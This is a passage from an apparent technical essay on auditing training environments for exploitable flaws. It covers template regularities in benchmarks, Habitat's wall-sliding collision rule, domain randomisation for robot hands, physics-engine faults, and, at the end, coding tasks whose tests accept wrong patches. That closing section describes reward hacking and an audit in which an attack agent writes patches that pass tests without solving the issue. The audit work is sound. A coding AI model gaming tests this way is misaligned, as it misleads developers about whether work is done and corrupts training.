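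On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning whose questions come from templates, this training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. The model could learn, for instance, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions was 2. On MMMU, a test of expert knowledge that doesn't use templates, the same training hardly changed the score because the model mostly relied on what it already knew. Even so, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. An auditor who plans to train a language model as an agent should also compare its scores without the input before and after such training, because only the regularities it can learn from the generated tasks are flaws in the generator.

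Brown and colleagues also trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress could have come from regularities in the templates. A simpler version of their method uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It trains in seconds and shows which features matter, so it could help an auditor find the setting that causes a regularity.

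Removing the suspicious questions can create new regularities. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would then indicate a different answer. Brown and colleagues therefore recalculate the scores after each batch of deletions. The owner of a generator can instead correct the generator's probabilities and rerun the test on new levels.

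### Methods that need a trained model

Several recent methods start from a model's mistakes. *UNMASK* (2026) takes cases where a cue suggests the wrong answer and checks whether a trained classifier gives that answer more often than it does when the cue is absent. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) also needs a trained model. It needs a separate set of examples too, because the model may have memorised its training data. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes methods that look for the examples a model learns most easily, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended features.

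These methods could help an auditor who has trained a pilot agent, but *UNMASK*'s test needs at least a few cases that contradict the cue, and there are none if the coin is always at the end of the level.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer in training, beyond what the intended feature provides, but adds none in deployment. To apply this definition, an auditor has to know what deployment will be like. The definition also does not cover some hidden invariants. In the corridor, if the agent can always see the goal, the rule "run right" adds no information, but an agent may still learn it.

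These tools are hard to apply to robot tasks mainly because they require each example to have one correct answer, while a robot makes hundreds of small movements. An auditor can predict something simpler instead, such as the first move of the shortest path in a maze. In LIBERO, the auditor could predict the position of the requested object from the instruction alone. Since each object stands in almost the same place in all 50 demonstrations of a task, a simple lookup table would probably have been accurate to within a few centimetres. This would have shown that the instruction shortcut was possible before anyone trained a robot.

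## Habitat: a simulated robot that slides along walls

In LIBERO, a robot arm could succeed by repeating a memorised movement because the objects hardly moved. Habitat, a simulator for robots that travel through buildings, has much more varied levels because they are 3D scans of real homes and offices. Its hidden regularity was in the dynamics, where a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping.

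### The task and the collision rule

In point-goal navigation, an agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point given only as a distance and direction. It has a camera, and a simulated GPS and compass report its position. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn by a fixed angle, or stop. An attempt succeeds if the agent uses the stop action within 0.2 m of the goal.

Habitat doesn't simulate the forces on the robot. It keeps a map of the floor area where the robot fits, and in its default setting it handles a forward move roughly like this:

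1. Calculate the point 0.25 m ahead.
2. If the robot fits there, move it there.
3. If an obstacle is in the way, find the closest nearby point where the robot does fit, and move it there instead.

A robot that drives into a flat wall at 45 degrees therefore moves about 0.18 m along the wall. Video games often work this way because it makes the controls smoother for human players. But many real robots have bumpers that stop them on contact.

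At a corner, the rule can produce a path that no real robot could take. Suppose a point-sized robot is touching a box 0.15 m before a corner, and one move takes it 0.20 m past the corner along the next side. The shortest route around the corner is 0.35 m. Habitat records the straight line between the two points, which is √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25 m long and goes through the box.

The usual measure of efficiency hid these shortcuts. It is called SPL (success weighted by path length), and Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, define it for one attempt as

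SPL = S × l / max(p, l)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest legal path, and p is the length of the agent's recorded path. If the shortest legal path is 10 m and the agent's recorded path is 9.5 m, the formula gives 10/10 = 1, the same as for a perfect legal path. Testing agents in new buildings didn't reveal the fault either, because the collision rule was the same in every building.

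### Nine models in a lab and in its replica

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) exposed the problem in *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?* by running the same agents in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. They arranged cardboard obstacles in the 6.5 by 10 m room in three ways, from easy to hard, and scanned each arrangement into Habitat. They gave the simulated robot the same dimensions and camera angle as the real one, a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot.

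The researchers trained nine navigation models in Habitat, one for each combination of three kinds of input (colour images, depth readings, and depth estimated from colour images) and three training settings. Each model trained for 500 million steps on 64 graphics processors. Only one setting allowed sliding, so three of the nine models trained with sliding.

Each model drove five routes three times in each of the three arrangements, for a total of 405 runs in the lab and 405 in the replica. A real run took about six minutes, so the lab tests took 40.5 hours, with a person watching throughout. The simulated tests took less than a minute.

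In the lab, position estimates from the robot's own wheel sensors were off by about 40 cm, twice the distance that counts as reaching the goal, so the team added a laser scanner that reduced the error to about 7 cm.

### The sim-to-real correlation coefficient

Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that does better in the simulator also does better on the robot. Their measure, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

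SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

Here sᵢ is model i's score in the simulator, rᵢ is its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means the simulated scores have almost no linear relationship to the real ones.

Consider three invented models and two invented simulators:

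| Model | Success in simulator 1 | Success in simulator 2 | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 96% | 60% | 80% |
| C | 98% | 36% | 56% |

In simulator 1, the models' scores differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2 points. On the robot, the scores differ from their average by −12, 18 and −6. The numerator is therefore 24 + 0 − 12 = 12, the denominator is √(8 × 504) = 63.5, and the SRCC is 0.19. Simulator 2 has an SRCC of exactly 1, although its scores are 20 points too low for every model, because the coefficient measures whether a simulator is useful for comparing models, regardless of whether its scores are right.

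Kadian and colleagues' first results for success looked much like simulator 1. With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, all but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. When the team investigated, they discovered the sliding. They then searched for the settings that gave the highest SRCC:

| | Challenge settings | Best settings |
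|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models ranked in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

### How much was due to sliding

The search varied whether the robot could slide and how much random error was added to its movements, in 11 steps from none to the full amount measured on real robots. The best combination was no sliding and no random error. The challenge settings had no random error either, so the whole improvement in the table came from switching off sliding.

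The best amount of error was zero, which is a little odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was too simple or didn't suit their robot and room. Whatever the reason, the setting with the highest SRCC isn't necessarily the most realistic one.

The team changed these settings only in the tests and kept the trained models fixed, so their results show that sliding distorts test scores but are weaker evidence about how it affects training. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but the three models trained with sliding had SPLs of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64 on the robot, against an average of 0.55 for the other six. Among the models that used only colour images, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61 on the robot, against 0.33 and 0.44 for the others. This comparison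 doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, because the models trained without it had also trained with random movement errors.

Switching off sliding in the simulator also lowered the scores of models that had never trained with it, by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.20 for those that had. Some of the inflation may have come from models learning to exploit sliding, but much of it arose because sliding let any agent keep moving after hitting a wall.

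### What nine models in one lab can support

With only nine models, the coefficient is imprecise. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the SRCC of 0.18 and 0.41 to 0.97 for the SRCC of 0.844. These intervals overlap, but the difference between the two figures is somewhat more reliable than the overlap suggests, because both come from the same models and the same real runs. The 0.844 is probably a bit too high, because the team picked the best of 22 combinations of settings and didn't test that combination on new models.

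A single model can change the SRCC a lot. If we add a fourth model to the invented example, with 10% success in simulator 1 and 5% on the robot, the SRCC rises from 0.19 to 0.91, even though the simulator is no better at ranking the three good models. Kadian and colleagues' result doesn't depend on an outlier in this way. Without the two models that did worst on the robot, their SRCC for SPL is still about 0.84.

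The coefficient also applied only to averages, and the simulator couldn't reliably predict how a model would do on a particular route. All the tests used one room, one type of robot and box-shaped obstacles, so they provide little evidence about carpets, chair legs or stairs.

Once the researchers knew where to look, they could see the simulated robot slide and the real one stop, so the evidence that sliding is a fault doesn't depend on the correlation. The comparison was useful mainly because it showed that something was wrong without anyone having to suspect the collision rule. Randomizing physical parameters would not have shown this, and it would have removed the fault only if someone had thought to vary the collision rule.

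This check takes a lot of resources: a robot, a replica of the place where it will run, and several trained pilot agents that differ enough in quality to be worth ranking.

### Would a cheaper check have found it first?

Habitat's evaluation already computes the recorded path length p and the shortest legal path length l. An auditor could catch impossible paths by flagging every attempt where p is smaller than l. Kadian and colleagues saw "better than optimal" paths, so this check would probably have caught some of them, without a robot and before anyone knew about sliding.

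For this check, the auditor should measure l to the point where the agent stopped rather than to the goal. An agent may stop 0.2 m from the goal, so a valid path can be slightly shorter than the shortest path to the goal.

Even then, a long detour can cancel out a cut corner. Testing each move separately would be better, by comparing the straight-line distance between the robot's old and new positions with the shortest legal distance between them. In the box example, these distances are 0.25 m and 0.35 m. This test doesn't need a trained agent, because one that moves at random will also bump into corners sometimes.

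Neither version catches a robot that slides along a flat wall, because the path along the wall is legal. An auditor could find the sliding by driving the simulated robot into a wall at an angle and seeing whether it keeps moving. This test takes a few minutes, but the auditor has to know that the real robot would stop.

Some programs record a collision only when the robot fails to move. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) compared this method with Habitat's own collision signal, which registers any move shortened by an obstacle. With sliding on, checking only for failed moves missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the attempts where contact occurred, because a sliding robot still moves.

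### The default that stayed

Sliding was also the default in several other simulators. Kadian and colleagues list MINOS, DeepMind Lab and AI2-THOR, and Batra and colleagues add the first version of Gibson. Batra and colleagues also describe the 2020 Habitat Challenge, whose organisers switched sliding off. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2020), three of the original researchers, also switched it off in their follow-up, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*.

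Habitat still enabled sliding by default, however, so researchers had to remember to switch it off in every new project. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, looked at the code of six published methods and found that five had switched sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, still used the default. Its code contained a file that switched sliding off, but no part of the program appeared to use it. Because Habitat projects combine several layers of configuration files, Monaci and colleagues installed and ran FGPrompt to check the setting.

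FGPrompt's agents have to find the place shown in a photograph. Its small network had seemed to do almost as well as DEBiT, a larger one whose visual part had practised comparing images beforehand. Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs in each setting:

| Design | Trained and tested with sliding | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt's | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| DEBiT | 90.5% | 81.7% |

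The gap between the designs grew from 7 points to 50. Researchers who relied on the scores with sliding would have concluded that the extra practice hardly mattered.

Training with sliding had some benefit here too. Monaci and colleagues found that, in tests without sliding, the small agent succeeded in 54.6% of attempts if it had trained with sliding and 31.7% if it had not. Further training without sliding raised the 54.6% to 65.7%. They suggest that an agent that keeps getting stuck rarely reaches the goal, and so gets little practice at recognising it. DEBiT didn't benefit in this way, and scored only 59.5% in the test without sliding after training with it. Developers may therefore have a reason to allow sliding early in training, but not in the final test.

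Sliding is still standard in tests where agents follow written directions through a building. Pham and colleagues tested six published agents on 1,839 routes with and without it:

| Agent | Success with sliding | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% |

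OmniNav ranks first among the agents when sliding is enabled and third when it is disabled. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed stated which setting they had used.

Most of the drop in success came from agents getting stuck. Pham and colleagues wrote a simple program that blocks a forward move if the same move has just failed or the depth camera shows an obstacle, then turns the robot towards free space. With sliding disabled, this program raised OmniNav's success rate from 31.4% to 60.7%. The agent could mostly find its way but could not reliably recover from collisions, a skill that the sliding rule had made unnecessary.

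Some developers include sliding on purpose. *Image2Sim* (2026), a system that generates navigation simulators from images, includes wall sliding and calls it "physically plausible". That may be true for some robots, such as a round one without a bumper that brushes a smooth wall. An auditor needs to know which robot the policy is for before judging the sliding rule.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones now

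Researchers who publish a simulator now often report the correlation between simulated and real results, and some of the figures are very high. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports 0.97 over 22 combinations of robot and task. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network to generate what the robot would see next, reports 0.99 over eight robot policies.

These figures aren't all comparable. A correlation over many tasks can be high just because some tasks are hard both in simulation and in reality, even if simulator results are a poor guide to which of two policies is better. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) tested this directly and found that the better policy also scored higher in the simulator in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the ninth, the policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on the real robot, but 37.5% and 73.75% in the simulator.

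Independent comparisons have produced less favorable results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action models in three simulators and on a real arm. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. The correlations also varied with the type of change the researchers made to the tests. For one simulator, the correlation was 0.99 when they reworded the instructions and 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. All these figures are quite uncertain because the study used five models and only five real attempts per model, task and type of change.

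The best simulator's average rose from 0.79 to 0.88 after the researchers gave the models a little extra training in it. More of this training eventually made the simulator a worse guide to which changes would cause the most trouble in reality, probably because the models began to fit the simulator's peculiarities.

There is reason for caution about all these correlations, because vision-language-action models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations and so have had little opportunity to learn to exploit a simulator's faults. Kadian and colleagues' models, by contrast, had each trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps in Habitat. A simulator could produce a perfect ranking of imitation-trained models and still contain a fault like sliding, which would matter as soon as someone used it for reinforcement learning.

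Industry is also starting to use replicas of real sites. Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, ran warehouse robots through the same static scenarios in a research centre and in its digital copy. Training in the copy, with photorealistic versions of the simulated images, helped raise the real robot's success rate from 65.3% to 91.7%. In their simulation benchmark, any collision ends the attempt and counts as a failure, so an agent can't gain by sliding.

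## Robot hands trained on randomised physics

Habitat used the same collision rule in every building, so agents never had to learn what to do when a wall stopped them. Roboticists often guard against dependence on a fixed rule with domain randomization, which trains a policy across random values of a simulator's physical or visual parameters in the hope that the real robot will behave like one more variation. Two robot-hand projects at OpenAI used the method extensively and reported in some detail what it failed to cover.

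### From random textures to random physics

The basic method has four steps:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as friction, mass, action delay and surface texture.
2. Give each parameter a range, such as 0.7 to 1.3 times its measured value.
3. At the start of each training attempt (an episode), draw a new value for every parameter.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average return over all these draws.

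Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, write the objective as the maximum over policies π of

E_{μ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ|π,μ)} [ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} ] ]

Here μ is the set of drawn values, ρ is the distribution they come from, τ is the trajectory the policy produces under those values, and E means an average. A policy that works at only one level of friction loses return whenever a different level is drawn. But because the objective is an average, the theorem from the maze section still applies, and a policy can fail on rare draws yet come close to the best score.

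Domain randomisation began with images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They varied the textures, lights, camera position and number of distracting objects, without trying to make the images realistic. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. They kept the table's height fixed because one uncalibrated camera gives little information about distance. The network could therefore rely on that height, and would probably misjudge positions on a taller table.

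Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physics by training a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including the table's height. The real arm succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts. They also trained other policies with some of the parameters held fixed. Success fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's links, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with fixed timing between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. The order of these four is uncertain because each policy had only 12 to 27 attempts. Timing and sensor noise clearly mattered a lot, though an auditor might well have started with friction.

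### What the hand needed

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 orientations in a row. The team randomized several groups of things:

- **Physics:** the block's size, the masses of the block and the hand, friction, joint damping, motor strength, joint limits and gravity.
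- **Observation noise:** errors in the measured positions of the block and fingertips.
- **Effects missing from the simulator:** slack in the tendons that move the fingers, delayed and noisy actions, irregular timing, position markers that briefly disappear, and small random pushes on the block.
- **Appearance:** colours, materials, lighting and camera position, for the network that located the block from images.

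They then trained policies with one of the first three groups removed, or with no randomization at all, and ran ten trials of each on the real hand. They interleaved the trials in case the hand changed during the day.

| Training simulation | Mean orientations in a row | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 18.8 | 13 |
| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No physics randomization | 3.5 | 2 |
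| No added effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| Nothing randomized | 1.1 | 0 |

Single-trial results ranged from 1 to 50 even for the best policy, so the difference between the first two rows could be luck. Observation noise seemed to matter more when cameras replaced the position markers, where training without it lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. The large drop without the added effects is the most useful result for an audit, because those effects weren't settings in the simulator and somebody had to know about them and write code for each one.

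Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with some other differences between the simulated and real hands by not giving the policy readings from the fingertip touch sensors. Those readings also depend on temperature and air pressure, which would have been hard to simulate. Leaving the readings out kept the policy from learning to depend on unrealistic simulated versions of them.

The simulator still differed from the real hand in some ways. Its motors turned the joints directly instead of pulling tendons, and its fingers were rigid. On the real hand, the block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. The team also tried a sphere but never got more than a few rotations in a row. They suggested that this was because they hadn't varied any parameters for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as screw holes.

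### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing ranges by hand took months of adjustment. For the follow-up, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) developed automatic domain randomization, which starts every physical parameter at a single calibrated value and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range.
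2. Draw all the other parameters from their own ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
4. After 240 results for that end of the range, take the average. If it is 20 goals or more, move the end outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inwards.

By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

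The researchers measured the overall spread by averaging the logarithm of each range's width. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical width, in the algorithm's own units. This table compares policies on the earlier block task, with ten trials each on the real hand:

| Ranges | Typical width | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | at most 0.71 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
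| Automatic, small | 0.41 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | 0.87 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 1.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 1.36 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 1.48 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The policies trained with wider ranges did better, but they had also trained for longer, so the table doesn't separate the two causes. The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the large automatic ones, because both policies trained for two weeks with the same settings. They scored about the same in simulation, but the policy with automatic ranges did about five times as well on the real hand. The simulated test drew from ranges very similar to the hand-set ones, so for the policy trained on hand-set ranges it was another case of testing on fresh levels from the same generator.

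Simulated scores were even more misleading for the network that located the cube from camera images. When it was trained without randomised images, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. Training with randomised images changed those errors to 6.5° and 7.8°.

On the Rubik's cube, ordinary software planned the moves and the policy only had to carry them out. The best policy completed a full 43-step scramble in two of ten trials when sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, it never completed one. A policy with hand-set ranges completed about two steps.

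Akkaya and colleagues also reran the original 2018 block policy. It averaged 4.0 orientations, down from 18.8, presumably because they had modified the hand since then. Although that policy had trained with every group of randomizations, it still depended on something about the 2018 hand.

### What stays fixed

A parameter that varies widely is no longer a hidden invariant. But developers can randomise only the parameters they think of, and everything else stays the same in every episode. An auditor could print every number in the simulator's configuration, cross out the ones that vary, and examine the rest.

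This wouldn't cover the equations that use those numbers. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that however widely developers randomize one simulator, it keeps the same contact solver (which calculates forces between touching objects), method of stepping through time and motor models.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where simulated robot arms put a can into a basket and it flew out because of a fault in the physics engine PhysX. PhysX ignored triangles below a certain size when it calculated distances, and small pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below that limit. The engine therefore calculated that the can was about 2 cm inside the wall when the two weren't touching, and threw it out at several metres per second. With a smaller limit, one policy's success rose from 89 to 98 in 100 new episodes.

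Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in the basket at 300 positions without any robot. In PhysX, the can flew out of the basket from 91% of them, and from 90% when they made it ten times heavier. Randomizing the can's mass would therefore have done almost nothing to expose the fault or stop an agent from adapting to it.

Akkaya and colleagues recognised that their algorithm couldn't randomize an effect missing from the simulator. Their partial remedy was to let a second network with random weights interfere with the hand:

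executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × random network's action

The researchers drew new weights for the network in each episode, and the algorithm adjusted α, the strength of the interference. The network also pushed on the cube. In simulated tests, this worked better than training an opponent to make the policy fail, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of disturbances. The method makes a policy less dependent on its actions having exactly the expected effect, but it is unlikely to reproduce something as specific as a screw hole in one place.

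The structure of the task stays fixed too. In both 2019 tasks, the requested orientation always had one face pointing straight up, and in the Rubik's cube task the hand turned only the top face. These simplifications were deliberate, but varying the physics would not show whether a policy depended on them. In the corridor example, an agent could train under a thousand different friction values and still learn to run to the right.

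### Combinations that no real object has

The automatic method draws each parameter independently of the others. If parameter i has the range from Lᵢ to Hᵢ, the probability density of a whole set of values is the product

P(μ) = 1/(H₁ − L₁) × 1/(H₂ − L₂) × … × 1/(H_d − L_d)

inside the ranges and zero outside them. Each value may be plausible while the combination isn't. The Rubik's cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 g. The smallest cube with the largest mass would have a density of about 1,340 kg/m³, which is heavier than water, and the largest cube with the smallest mass would have about 125 kg/m³, which is roughly as light as cork. In Peng and colleagues' study, one link of the arm could have four times its normal mass while the next had a quarter.

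Such combinations do no harm if the policy can handle them, and Akkaya and colleagues wanted as much diversity as possible. But the combinations use up training time and remove relationships that hold in reality. For example, larger cubes of the same material are heavier, but a policy trained on independent draws can't learn to judge a cube's weight from its size.

The algorithm also sets only one parameter at a time to the end of its range and draws the others at random. The average can therefore stay above the threshold even if the policy always fails when two particular parameters are both extreme. An auditor who suspects such a pair has to test it directly.

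### Running the policy in a second engine

Developers often train a policy in one physics engine and run it, unchanged, in another, because two engines are unlikely to have all the same faults.

D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *SKooP*, trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs in the simulator Isaac Gym and then tested it in MuJoCo. During training they randomized the friction, the added mass and the pushes, but left rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed, at Isaac Gym's default of zero. They report that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. Every real rotor has some inertia, so the error was in the Isaac Gym setting.

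With a small positive rotor inertia, the robot completed every reported test in both engines. It followed movement commands about equally well in both, but its mean squared error in turning speed was about 0.50 in MuJoCo, compared with 0.17 in Isaac Gym under ordinary friction. Another row of results, apparently for the same conditions, gives 0.23 for Isaac Gym, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the engines is larger than the difference between those two rows. Both engines used the same rotor inertia in these tests, so something else must have caused the gap. D'Elia and colleagues didn't trace the cause.

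A second engine can also test a simulator that is itself a neural network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared nine compressed versions of a learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Policies trained in three of the versions could walk in a separate physics model, and policies from the other six could not. The paper also reports a planned test of whether prediction error over 100 steps would rank the versions in the same way. The result was inconclusive, so running the policies is the safer test for now.

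A policy may do worse in the second engine simply because the task is harder there. *UniLab* (2026) therefore tests one policy from each engine in both engines, and scores each policy with the reward settings from its own training. If both policies do worse in the same engine, that engine is probably harder. If each does worse in the engine it wasn't trained in, each probably depends on something in its own engine.

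Testing a policy in a second simulator can only rule out dependence on things that differ between the two simulators. *GBC* (2025) trained a humanoid policy in Isaac Sim and took its success in MuJoCo as confirmation that it hadn't overfitted to Isaac Sim. But if the robot's description gives the wrong mass for a leg and both simulators read the same description, the policy will pass the test even though the mass is wrong.

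The second engine can also be wrong. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) follows common practice in testing humanoid policies in MuJoCo, because earlier work found its dynamics closer to reality than Isaac Gym's. In Zhou and colleagues' test, MuJoCo threw the can out of the basket in only 5% of positions, partly because its default setting separates overlapping objects gently. When they made it separate the objects faster, the figure rose to 42%.

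Developers can also train in several engines at once. Lei and colleagues trained a humanoid in three simulators, Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, then tested it in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. The humanoid's success at following recorded human movements was 52.8% higher than that of a policy trained only in Isaac Sim. They also prove that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap to reality than any single one, assuming that some mixture of their dynamics is closer to the real dynamics than any one simulator's. That assumption can fail when the simulators share a fault, and Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim are both built on PhysX.

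### Fitting the simulator to the robot

When two engines disagree, measurements of the real robot can show which is closer to reality. In the 2018 project, the team moved each finger through its range for a few minutes, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted 264 parameter values to make the simulated joint angles match the real ones. They then centred the randomisation ranges on these values.

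The error that remains after fitting is the most informative result for an audit. If no set of values makes the simulation match the real hand, the simulation's equations are probably wrong. Akkaya and colleagues noticed such a mismatch in the two outer joints of each finger, which share a tendon. In the simulation, both joints moved about the same distance. In the real hand, the joint nearer the palm bent first. They added a simulated tendon and pulleys, then fitted the parameters again. On a simplified Rubik's cube, a policy trained in the old simulation averaged 4.8 successful turns on the real hand, and one trained in the new simulation averaged 14.3, with ten trials each. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added tendon and pulleys and how much from the refitted parameters.

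The fingers moved without touching anything during these measurements, so the fit gave no information about friction against the cube and couldn't have revealed the screw holes.

The choice of movements matters because a robot that stands still reveals little about its motors. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) chooses them with Fisher information, which measures how much the data can reveal about a parameter. For one measurement with normally distributed noise,

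information about μ = (change in the predicted measurement per unit change in μ)² / (variance of the noise)

If doubling a leg's mass would barely change the predicted movement, you can't estimate the mass from a recording of that movement. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* first fits the simulator to ordinary movements, then picks commands that should be more informative and fits it again. On a real four-legged robot (the Go2) and a humanoid (the G1), its policies followed commands significantly more accurately than policies trained with domain randomization.

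This is evidence against randomizing everything when a robot is available to measure. But a fitted parameter is constant again, so the policy can come to depend on it. That is fine while the value is accurate, but it may become inaccurate when a tendon stretches or someone replaces a motor, as the second run of the 2018 policy suggests.

### What wide ranges cost

Without randomization, the 2018 hand policy needed about three years of simulated experience, which took an hour and a half of real time. With everything randomized, it needed about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of real time, to reach the same performance.

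Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a hand can turn a block quickly or slowly. A quick turn earns 10 points if the block is easy to grip, but if the block is slippery the hand drops it and loses 20. A slow turn always earns 4. If a share p of training blocks are slippery, quick turns earn 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p on average, which is less than 4 once p exceeds 0.2. A policy that can't tell the blocks apart will then always turn slowly, even if the real block is never slippery.

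One approach is to give the policy a memory so that it can work out which kind of block it is holding. In the 2018 study, a network with memory reached a median of 13 orientations on the real hand, compared with 3.5 for one without, although the team ran these trials at different times. In simulation, the 2019 policy took about 5.6 seconds to turn the whole cube over the first time, but only about 4 seconds per turn later in the trial. When Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory partway through, the policy slowed down again before recovering, which suggests that it had been learning about the particular cube and hand.

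Memory doesn't help if the policy never learns the task. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed randomisation ranges, the policies took longer to learn with wider ranges, and they expect training to fail altogether if the task is hard enough and the ranges are wide enough. In simulated tests, policies learned much faster when the ranges were widened gradually than with any of the fixed ranges.

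*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes training a robot in two simulators. The robot first learns its movements in IsaacLab, which has better tools for reinforcement learning. A new policy then learns to imitate those movements in a MuJoCo model fitted to the real robot, and runs on the hardware without further training. The second stage is a natural place to audit, because a movement that relied on a peculiarity of IsaacLab should be hard to reproduce in the fitted model.

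## Coding tasks whose tests accept wrong answers

Randomising a simulator's physics does not fix faults in the reward. Such faults are common in coding tasks, where the reward usually comes from software tests written for another purpose.

Developers build these tasks from the history of real software projects. The agent, a language model, gets an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) and the project's repository (its source files) as it was before the fix. It works inside a container, an isolated environment where the code can run. The agent searches the files, runs commands and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program then runs the task's tests, and the reward is typically 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Each task also has a reference solution, the fix that the project's maintainers accepted, which the agent isn't supposed to see.

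In a common training method, the model attempts each task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the passing attempts, including any with wrong patches, which get the same 0.75 as correct ones.

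Before using a task, developers usually check that its tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that this check doesn't include any wrong patches. The person who wrote the tests usually had the fix already and wanted to know if the bug came back, so the tests may not reject patches that are wrong in other ways. Liu and colleagues found that a plausible wrong patch still earned full reward on 5,351 (30%) of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check.

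Weak tests create a hidden regularity by rewarding certain wrong patches every time the model writes them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, contrasts this with random scoring errors, which average out over many attempts.

### Attacking the tests, then checking the exploits

Shreshth Rajan measured how often tests accept wrong patches in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The main audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real issues from GitHub, and worked as follows:

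1. An attack agent reads the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. The patches that the attack agent is fairly confident about go through the task's tests in its container.
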